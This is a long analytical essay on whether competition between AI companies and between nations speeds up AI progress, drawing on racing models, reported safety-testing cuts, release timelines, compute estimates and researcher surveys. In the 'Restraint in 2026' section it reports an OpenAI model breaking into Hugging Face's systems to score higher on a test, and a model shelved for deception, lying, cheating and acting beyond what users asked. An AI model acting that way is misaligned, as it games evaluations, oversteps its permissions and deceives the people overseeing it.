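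Those who defend the term "arms race" first point out that AI has military as well as civilian uses, and that the United States and China are both investing in it for their armed forces. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy aims for "decisive superiority on the battlefield", while Chinese military planners speak of "intelligentized warfare". *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the race as a fact and R1 as a new stage in it. The heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies have also said that AGI is their goal, even if the government's plans leave it out.

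Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an arms race. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a thesis from the University of Chicago, distinguishes competition over enabling resources, such as chips and talent, from competition over usable weapons and competition that governments regard as a matter of survival. It concludes that the rivalry between the United States and China has elements of all three but is mainly about resources. On this evidence, "arms race" reasonably describes the competition over chips and military AI. The claim that both governments are racing toward AGI has much weaker support, because that goal hardly appears in Beijing's published plans.

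### How talk of a race could start one

Some critics believe that calling AI development an arms race can create the rivalry the phrase describes. If American officials say the country must beat China, Congress has a reason to fund military AI and restrict chip sales. Chinese leaders can then cite these measures as a threat and urge their own companies and local governments to catch up. American officials then see China's response as evidence that the race was real all along. He and Heeks found this argument in several works they reviewed, including the claim that Beijing presents AI as a security matter partly to mobilize companies and local officials.

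Some events fit the argument. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after years of warnings about China. In July 2025 the US government declared a race for global dominance at the start of its AI plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. But the budget might have grown without the rhetoric, because military planners also respond to what a rival can do. Isolating the effect of the rhetoric would require a case in which it changed but the underlying rivalry did not.

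Calling AI an arms race could also slow its development. He and Heeks describe the concern that suspicion between the two countries discourages joint research and drives scientists away, reducing the output of both. So even if talk of a race changes behavior, more of it need not mean faster progress. What companies did under pressure from rivals is better evidence.

### Race wording and the pace of AI

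Journalists describe AI as a race partly out of habit and partly because of events in AI. In the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention*, Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl compare this coverage to election reporting that focuses on who is ahead. They quote the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who warns that the horse-race metaphor can give a false sense of how quickly progress will continue, because horses run along a track and AI progress does not follow a straight line. Piper and Pearman found that habit also affects tone. North American news about AI was more negative than news from China, India and the Middle East, but so was North American news about everything else.

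People now also argue publicly about the pace of AI, which creates more coverage that mentions speed. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that whether to slow down or speed up AI development was a central part of the debate over how people should use it. Articles that call for a pause and articles that call for victory over China may both describe AI as racing ahead without citing any measurement of its pace.

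Even a perfect count of how often the press frames AI as a competition would be a poor indicator of acceleration, because competition is about relative position. A race becomes more exciting when the runner behind catches up, even if the leader has slowed. DeepSeek's R1 caused alarm by narrowing the gap between the United States and China, which could have happened whether the best models were improving faster, more slowly or at the same rate as before.

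## Evidence that competition makes AI companies move faster

Showing that competition changes what AI companies do requires evidence that a company changed its plans because of a rival. Ideal evidence would include a release date or testing schedule from before the rival's move, another from after it, and an internal record of the reason for the change. Outsiders rarely see all of this, so they rely on leaked memos, anonymous employees and published safety policies. Even a clear reaction to a rival may not speed up AI development. If a company rushes out a model it has already built, customers get that model sooner, but the next one may take just as long to develop.

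### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the argument that rivals trade safety for speed. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

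A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is low, teams differ little in skill, so skipping precautions can easily decide the race.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/µ. Its expected loss is ε/n, because it adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins and has a 1/n chance of winning. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or stay at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, and so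 less likely to suffer from its own risk-taking, while the benefit of lowering safety stays the same.

The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
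| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is higher when teams know more about capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e (up to full safety), so it cuts precautions when a rival is close. The risk in the table also rises with the number of teams, except at high values of µ when teams know only their own capability. More teams then lower the risk, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win.

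These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that every precaution slows a team down, and that all teams choose once and have the same enmity toward each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also assumes that a disaster hurts all teams equally. In practice, AI companies release models several times a year, and the runner-up still has customers. Some safety work also improves the product, since few customers want a model that ignores instructions.

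The model's main limitation as evidence about the pace of AI is that it doesn't represent time. It assigns each team's capability at random, so a team can't respond to a rival by hiring researchers or buying chips, only by dropping precautions. The model therefore gives a reason to expect less testing under competition, but it doesn't predict how much sooner better AI would arrive or whether progress would keep speeding up.

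In newer models, firms choose their speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. They race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model ignorance was the safest condition. The results probably differ because firms that have agreed to go slowly need to check that the other is doing so, while in a race that happens only once there is nothing to check.

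Some evidence also comes from people playing such a game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in a two-player AI race and found that falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. This fits the case in which weaker teams take more risks, though a player in an experiment has far less to lose than a company.

### The "code reds" at Google and OpenAI

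The best-documented reaction to a rival is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times the following month that Google's management had declared a "code red". According to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, the company moved staff from several departments to AI prototypes and products, with a conference in May as the target. In January 2023 the New York Times reviewed a slide presentation in which Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products and a version of its search engine with chatbot features that year. The article, which Deccan Herald reprinted, described the code red as "upending existing plans".

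This case comes close to the ideal record, with a known trigger, a change of plan and an internal document that reporters had seen. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a language model that Google had shown in 2021. ChatGPT clearly hastened the release of this technology, but Google had already developed it. The reassigned staff may also have sped up Google's later research, but that effect is harder to trace.

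Three years later, in December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own as Google's Gemini gained ground. In a memo reported by Fortune (2025), he wrote that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, that the model beat Gemini 3 in the company's internal tests, and that ChatGPT still needed major improvements.

A model that is a week from release and already has test results must have been in development well before the memo. The code red could have moved its release by days or weeks, but it can't have prompted most of the work. The memo is better evidence that OpenAI watched Google closely and changed its priorities in response. Whether it also sped up OpenAI's research would depend on what happened to the projects that lost staff or attention.

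### Shorter testing and weaker promises

Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts cuts in precautions, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave to safety testing. The time fell from months to days, according to Semafor's summary of the report, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes a current tester calling the change "reckless". Testing had also become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), which reports that the Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter.

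Eight sources make it likely that testing time fell. The reason is less certain, because the comparison is between a new generation of model and later releases that may have changed less. OpenAI explained the change four days after the report in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), writing that it could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and had built automated tests to keep up. Automation could shorten testing without making it worse, but that does not explain why testers objected.

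Cutting testing time also has a limited effect on pace. If a company that holds every model back six months for testing reduces that to one week, customers get each later model almost six months sooner. For a short while, releases come unusually close together and progress looks faster. After that, new models arrive at the old rate, because building them takes as long as before. This one-time gain would lead to lasting acceleration only if earlier releases also helped the research, for example by bringing in money.

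The same update to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has occurred. It must then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after the reports of shorter testing.

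The last condition limits the downward spiral in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team cuts safeguards a little in response to the others. If two companies adopted and obeyed this clause, the first could lower its safeguards to just above the second's, but the second could not then go below the first. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected pressure from less careful rivals. It would show a change in behavior only if OpenAI used it, which the company has promised to announce. Not every loosening in the update concerned rivals. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, and that the company's stated reason was that such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm.

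In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training a model that reached a dangerous threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Semafor reported that an executive told Time magazine this was partly because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company itself gave competition as a reason, which is stronger evidence of motive than anonymous complaints. The effect on pace is uncertain, because dropping the pledge removed a possible future stop but did not speed up research that month.

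### Restraint in 2026

Several events later that year suggest that AI companies can slow down despite competition. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In August OpenAI had still not announced a date for resuming its largest reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

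In the next case of restraint, OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

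The cancellation is unusually good evidence because there was a planned date, a confirmed change and a stated reason. It shows that a company in a close race can decide on its own to hold back a model. But it probably hurt OpenAI less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, so the company still had a new model to sell, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a commercial liability as well as a danger. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November, so the cancellation only briefly delayed an improved model and did not amount to a general slowdown.

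In a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in the Axios title, each party does better by competing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back. Many people inside the companies described their position similarly. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories cite "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

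The open letter is testimony from employees who can observe the pressure directly, but they chose to sign it and wanted the government to act. According to a count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind.

On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to pace development. Within nine hours, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China's, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same logic when every team knows the others' capabilities, since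 the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead.

Endorsing a slowdown is only talk, so it deserves as much doubt as talk of an arms race. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have had to publicly put safety first to avoid a harsher crackdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

Slowing down together carries a legal risk. Six days after the essay, subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself but consider an agreement among rivals to do so a breach of antitrust law (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said that companies need not wait for one. Felstead (2025), in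 *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had warned that fear of antitrust law could deter even beneficial cooperation. If so, the law itself helps keep the companies competing on speed. The plaintiffs assume that competition makes AI improve faster but have yet to prove it.

### Changes of leader and the time between releases

Some observers measure the overall strength of rivalry by counting how often the lead changes, because individual episodes can't show it. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, reports that the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index passed from one company to another 12 times between March 2023 and November 2026. That makes 13 periods of leadership in 44 months, with an average length of about 3.4 months.

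The number of lead changes measures how close the companies are, and it can fall when progress speeds up. Suppose two companies each release a model every six months, three months apart, and each model scores 6 points higher than that company's last one. If their scores start close enough, the lead changes every three months and the top score rises by 12 points a year. If one company then doubles its improvement to 12 points per model, it pulls ahead and the lead stops changing, although the top score now rises twice as fast.

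The scores are also too imprecise for an exact count. The record rose by 52 points over the whole period, from 122 to 174, so the 12 changes of leader raised it by at most about 4 points each on average. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points and could create or erase a change of leader years after it happened. The total also gives only an average rate for the whole period, so it cannot show whether the lead has begun to change more often.

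Short intervals between releases also don't establish that progress is fast. The rate of progress is the size of each step divided by the time it took, and frequent releases often mean smaller steps. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna later in the month, with GPT-6.1 due in October. Gangwar (2026) called this "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, but the release dates don't show how much each model improved on the last.

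| Releases per year | Improvement per release | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 3 points | 12 points |
| 12 | 1 point | 12 points |

OpenAI's remark about improving models without major training runs supports the same conclusion. A company that once waited for a new generation of models can now release each improvement when it is ready. Some releases may not be improvements. Sol and Luna share a version number with Astra, so they may be variants of a single advance, perhaps for different prices or uses.

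Frequent releases could still be a response to competition, since a company that releases every small gain spends less time behind its rivals. They can also make the public record more up to date, because less progress remains unreleased. A shift from yearly to monthly releases would shorten the average delay before progress becomes public, bringing the same one-time gain as shorter testing.

### Why firms adopt AI

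Competition also affects the firms that buy AI. A law firm may subscribe because a rival has cut its fees, even if it doubts the tools work well. KPMG suggested in 2021 that executives feared being left behind. A direct test would be to ask firms why they adopted AI and count how many mention competitors.

In its 2019 Annual Business Survey, which covered AI use from 2016 to 2018, the Census Bureau asked firms why they used AI. According to TechInformed, the most common reasons were improving the quality or reliability of processes, upgrading outdated processes, automating tasks and expanding the range of goods or services. Keeping up with competitors was not among them. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show how many firms have since adopted AI because of their rivals.

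The surveys may also understate the role of competition in the earlier years. A shop that adds a chatbot because the shop across the street has one could truthfully say that it wanted to improve its service. To separate these motives, researchers would have to ask firms whether they would have adopted AI that year if none of their competitors had.

Stated motives are a weak guide to what firms later did. In a July 2026 working paper described by TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the motives with later results by industry. Where firms had wanted to automate tasks, for example, the economists found no statistically significant relative fall in labor's contribution to output growth.

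Firms' expectations are less direct evidence. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, according to the same paper, but it grew by 14 percent. In a later period, adoption exceeded expectations. Firms that panic about their rivals might well adopt AI sooner than planned, but they might also do so if the tools improved or became cheaper, so this later growth is weak evidence of competitive pressure.

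### Which way the cause runs

Competition and fast progress occurred together after 2022, and this has several possible explanations. Rivalry may make companies work harder and release products sooner, as Google did after ChatGPT came out. Progress may also create rivalry. Google declared a "code red" because ChatGPT was good enough to threaten its search engine.

Investment could increase both competition and the pace of progress. Investors who expect large profits from AI fund several companies at once, which produces more rivals and more computing power. The added computing power could lead to better models even if no company paid attention to the others. OpenAI's position in December 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the effects of investment and competition. Fortune reported that OpenAI hoped to raise another $100 billion and needed growing revenue to satisfy investors. OpenAI therefore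 had a financial reason to hurry as well as a competitive one, and losing customers to Google would have made the money harder to raise.

Rivalry can also slow progress. When ten companies train similar models in secret, they use ten times the computing power to get much the same result, and none of them can run an experiment as large as their combined chips would allow. They also compete for researchers, and by the time of Altman's memo, dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left for the startup Thinking Machines or Meta's new AI laboratory. Such moves spread knowledge but interrupt work, and their net effect on the best models is unknown. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. The model excludes any extra investment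 that a race attracts.

Gains on capability measures sped up in 2024, closer to the arrival of reasoning models than to either code red. This timing suggests that a technical advance mattered more than a sudden rise in rivalry, though competition may still have led other companies to copy the technique sooner.

OpenAI paused its largest training run in the summer of 2026. If fear of OpenAI was driving its rivals' pace, they had less reason to hurry during the pause. Yet AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR. That counts against the simplest account, in which a company speeds up only when a rival does. But Anthropic could have treated the pause as a chance to pull ahead, and its use of AI in research was growing at the same time.

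Companies' internal schedules would be more informative than any of these comparisons, because they record what a company was planning before a rival acted. The antitrust suit could reveal some of them. To show that an agreement harmed subscribers, the plaintiffs would need evidence of what the companies would have released without the agreement, and when.

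## Research papers, computing power and researchers' own impressions

If competition speeds up AI development, it should lead to more discoveries, larger training runs or better algorithms. Outsiders can count papers, estimate how much computing power goes into each model, and ask researchers whether their field seems to be moving faster.

### Papers on arXiv

arXiv is a free server where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers, usually before peer review. In October 2026 Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave its submissions for three Septembers.

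| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

The number of submissions doubled in about eight years and then again in two, so growth sped up. But these totals are poor evidence about AI research after 2020. They cover every field on the server, and machine learning could have grown much faster or slower than the total. The eight-year period also began before 2020 and ended after it, so its average growth of 10 percent a year would hide any change around 2020.

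AI tools are another likely cause of the recent jump. Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author across open repositories, and says these tools are helping to drive it by making parts of research faster and easier. The increase could mean that each author is making more discoveries or that each discovery now yields more papers.

Suppose a researcher needs three months to find a result and one month to write it up, and so publishes three papers a year. If AI cuts the writing to a week, the researcher can find and publish 3.7 results a year, and the paper count correctly shows a gain of 23 percent. But a second paper now takes only another week, so the researcher may decide to split every result in two. That would produce 6.9 papers a year from 3.4 results, more than doubling the original number of papers with a 14 percent increase in results.

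Before AI tools, the work of writing limited how many papers one person could submit, and arXiv's volunteer moderators intervened only when someone far exceeded that limit. On October 1, 2026, arXiv replaced this informal limit with a cap of two new papers a month per submitter, which Boboris called a stopgap. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. The cap may have had some effect, but one month is too short to tell.

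The researcher who blogs as telescoper (2026) pointed out that the rule limits only the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting. arXiv has also tightened its rules on review articles in computer science after a flood of AI-generated ones, The Decoder reported. Both changes make submission counts harder to interpret, because a future fall could reflect stricter rules and a rise could reflect authors learning to work around them.

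Paper counts also leave out research that companies don't publish. AI companies usually treat even the size of their training runs as a trade secret, so most figures for computing power are estimates by outsiders.

### How to estimate algorithmic efficiency

A new model may be better because its developer used more training compute or because the developer used it more efficiently. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. The group, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

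C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The number k says how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms.

Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a simple comparison with older models cannot show which of the two helped. Ho and colleagues therefore looked at Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained each generation in several sizes with the same recipe, so within a generation b is the same and any difference in capability should come from compute. The average k over three generations was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 points.

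Once they had k, they could calculate b for other models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 points a year. To get the same gain only by adding compute, a developer would need about six times as much (e^(0.297/0.168)). So the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

This figure is very uncertain, mainly because each generation of LLaMA gives a different k. The table shows the estimated yearly gain in efficiency for each generation, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

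| Models used to estimate k | k | Gain among the most capable models | Gain among the models with the best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 8-fold (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 4-fold (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 30-fold (20 to 40) |

A low k means that extra compute does little, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimate for the most capable models would be four- or fivefold. The estimate also depends on which models are counted. The last column tracks the models that had the highest b at the time, even if larger models outperformed them, and its central estimate is ninefold.

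Earlier work by Ho had put the gain at about threefold a year, a figure that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still used. The threefold and sixfold estimates use different data and methods, so the increase does not mean that algorithmic progress doubled in speed. The choice of estimate makes a large difference to long-run calculations, since over five years a threefold yearly gain compounds to 243-fold and a sixfold gain to 7,776-fold.

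The value of b may also reflect more than algorithms, since it includes every improvement that training compute does not explain, including better data. Reasoning models use extra computing power while they answer, which F leaves out, so the formula treats some of the resulting improvement as algorithmic progress. The formula also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues suspected that the savings might come faster at large scales but had too little data to check.

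### Growth in effective compute

The same results imply that training compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year. The leading models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year. If better algorithms supplied 0.297 of this, larger training runs supplied the other 0.253, which would have required multiplying compute by e^(0.253/0.168) each year. This estimate is rough because the two trends come from slightly different sets of models.

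*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observed that gains in hardware and in algorithms multiply. Their product is the growth in effective compute, the measure METR's forecasters used.

| Year | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6 | 27 |
| 2 | 20 | 36 | 729 |

Effective compute growing 27-fold a year is growing extremely fast, but at a constant rate. That rate would rise only if training compute or efficiency began to grow faster without an offsetting slowdown in the other. If training compute grew only twofold a year, for instance, efficiency would have to improve 13.5-fold a year to keep the total at 27.

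Growth in training compute could realistically slow because most of it depends on increased spending. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year. The remaining growth, about 3.5-fold a year, must have come mostly from developers spending more on each training run, and no company can more than triple its spending every year for long.

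An average of 4.5-fold cannot show whether training compute grew faster after 2020 than before. But it can help test whether larger training runs explain the speed-up in capability in 2024, when the yearly gain on Ho and colleagues' scale rose from about 0.35 to 0.69 points. It is implausible that larger runs alone caused this, because the yearly growth factor of compute would have had to become about seven times as large, for example going from threefold to 22-fold. Ho and colleagues point to reasoning models, which they regard as an advance in algorithms.

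The 2020 paper also proposed that if efficiency improved only twofold every five years, or about 15 percent a year, this would clearly indicate that algorithmic progress had slowed. Even the older estimate of threefold a year is far above that rate.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

Anthropic co-founder Kaplan wrote on December 4, 2026, that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models anywhere at the time. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that some had needed far fewer and that outsiders generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

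Ho and colleagues' central estimate attributes 54 percent of the yearly gain in capability to better algorithms (0.297/0.55), which is too small a share to support "dominated." The share is 47 percent with the k from LLaMA 2 and 73 percent with the k from LLaMA 3.1. Kaplan could still be right about Anthropic, or about 2026, because Ho and colleagues' data end in 2025 and are averaged over many developers.

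Anthropic has an interest in saying that its progress comes from clever research, and McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, although he cannot see their data. But the disclosure also went against Anthropic's interests. McCandlish used it to argue that rules for large AI developers should apply to models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold the company had earlier supported as a starting point. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and he acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors.

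If outsiders have overestimated Claude's training compute, they have probably underestimated how efficient its algorithms are. Suppose a public database lists a model at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but training it took only 10²⁶. In Ho and colleagues' formula, this error lowers the model's b by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18 points, which is about seven months of algorithmic progress. If the error were the same proportion every year, the trend would not change. But if the overestimates have grown over time, efficiency has improved faster than outsiders think.

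Training compute is therefore a weak indicator of pace on its own. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would achieve the same result as 36 times that number in 2024, so models could improve quickly while training compute stayed flat. Computing power still matters, because the 10²⁶ figure covers only the training of a finished model, and researchers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. McCandlish still considers it an important foundation of AI research, though he thinks progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI does more of that research.

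### Whether researchers felt a speed-up

AI researchers surveyed three years earlier ranked the causes of progress differently. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked them how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less progress in algorithms or less effort by researchers would have slowed it least. They were judging a different period from Kaplan, and so many of them answered 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

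The survey was the third in a series led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, following surveys in 2016 and 2022. All three included questions about which area of AI respondents had worked in longest, and whether that area had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time there. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the results for all three years in the journal version of the paper (2025).

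| Survey | Faster in the second half | Faster in the first half | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% | 23% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% | 23% |

Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that AI progress accelerated over the respondents' careers. The median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area, so that person was comparing roughly late 2018 to early 2021 with the two and a half years that followed. Sixty percent is a clear majority, and the respondents know the research well.

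The answers give little evidence that the pace changed after 2020, though. The largest majority came in 2016, four years before GPT-3. A majority reported a speed-up in all three surveys, so the answers are no better than the executives' for showing when the pace changed. The question also did not ask how much faster progress had become, so the share reporting a speed-up could fall even as the speed-up grew.

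The question also does not reliably distinguish steady growth from accelerating growth. A researcher who watched some ability double every year could truthfully report more progress in the second half, although the growth rate never changed.

Memory probably biases the answers in the same direction, since recent advances are easier to recall and newcomers may not recognize the important work of their first years. But the share reporting a speed-up rose only four points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between them. If recent memories drove most of the answers, the share would probably have risen more.

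Selection bias is harder to rule out. Researchers may move into growing areas and leave those that stall, so the people still publishing in an area will tend to have seen it speed up. Only 15 percent of those invited in 2023 took part, despite a $50 reward, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by describing the survey only vaguely in the invitation, and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

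### How forecasts moved between 2022 and 2023

Survey respondents also estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. In 2016 their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2061. That date was 2060 in the summer of 2022 and 2047 in October 2023. Between the last two surveys, the forecast date on a similar question, about when machines could take over every occupation, moved from 2164 to 2116.

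Adjusted for the 14 months that had passed, respondents' expected wait had fallen by about a third on both questions. They may have thought that AI was moving faster, or that it was already further along than they had realized, which would shorten the forecast even if the pace had not changed.

The surveys' more specific forecasts changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, respondents in 2023 expected AI to manage 21 sooner and 11 later than respondents had in 2022. The average expected date became one year earlier. Cutting the wait by a third would have brought a task nine years away three years closer. Respondents in 2023 also expected 15 of 18 tasks later than respondents had in 2016, which is hard to reconcile with a general belief that AI had advanced faster than expected.

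The wording of the questions affected the forecasts more than the 14 months between surveys did. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a given chance of being able to do all tasks put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those asked for the chance within a fixed number of years put it 34 years away. Forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations differed by about 70 years, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates depend on judgment calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

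These problems cast doubt on the dates themselves more than on the change between them, since both surveys used the same questions and gave the two wordings equal weight. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. A difference in who responded does not explain the change well either. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the original two held much the same opinions as the rest.

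The shift in opinion was therefore probably real, but opinion can shift this far in either direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey in which some of the 2016 respondents answered again. By then, shortly before GPT-3, their combined date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076.

The 2023 survey came almost a year before the first reasoning models, so it can't show whether researchers noticed the faster gains that began in 2024. In a July 2025 reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey would be out soon. Researchers would have answered that survey while the change was still under way.

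## Benchmark trends and the test for a change of pace

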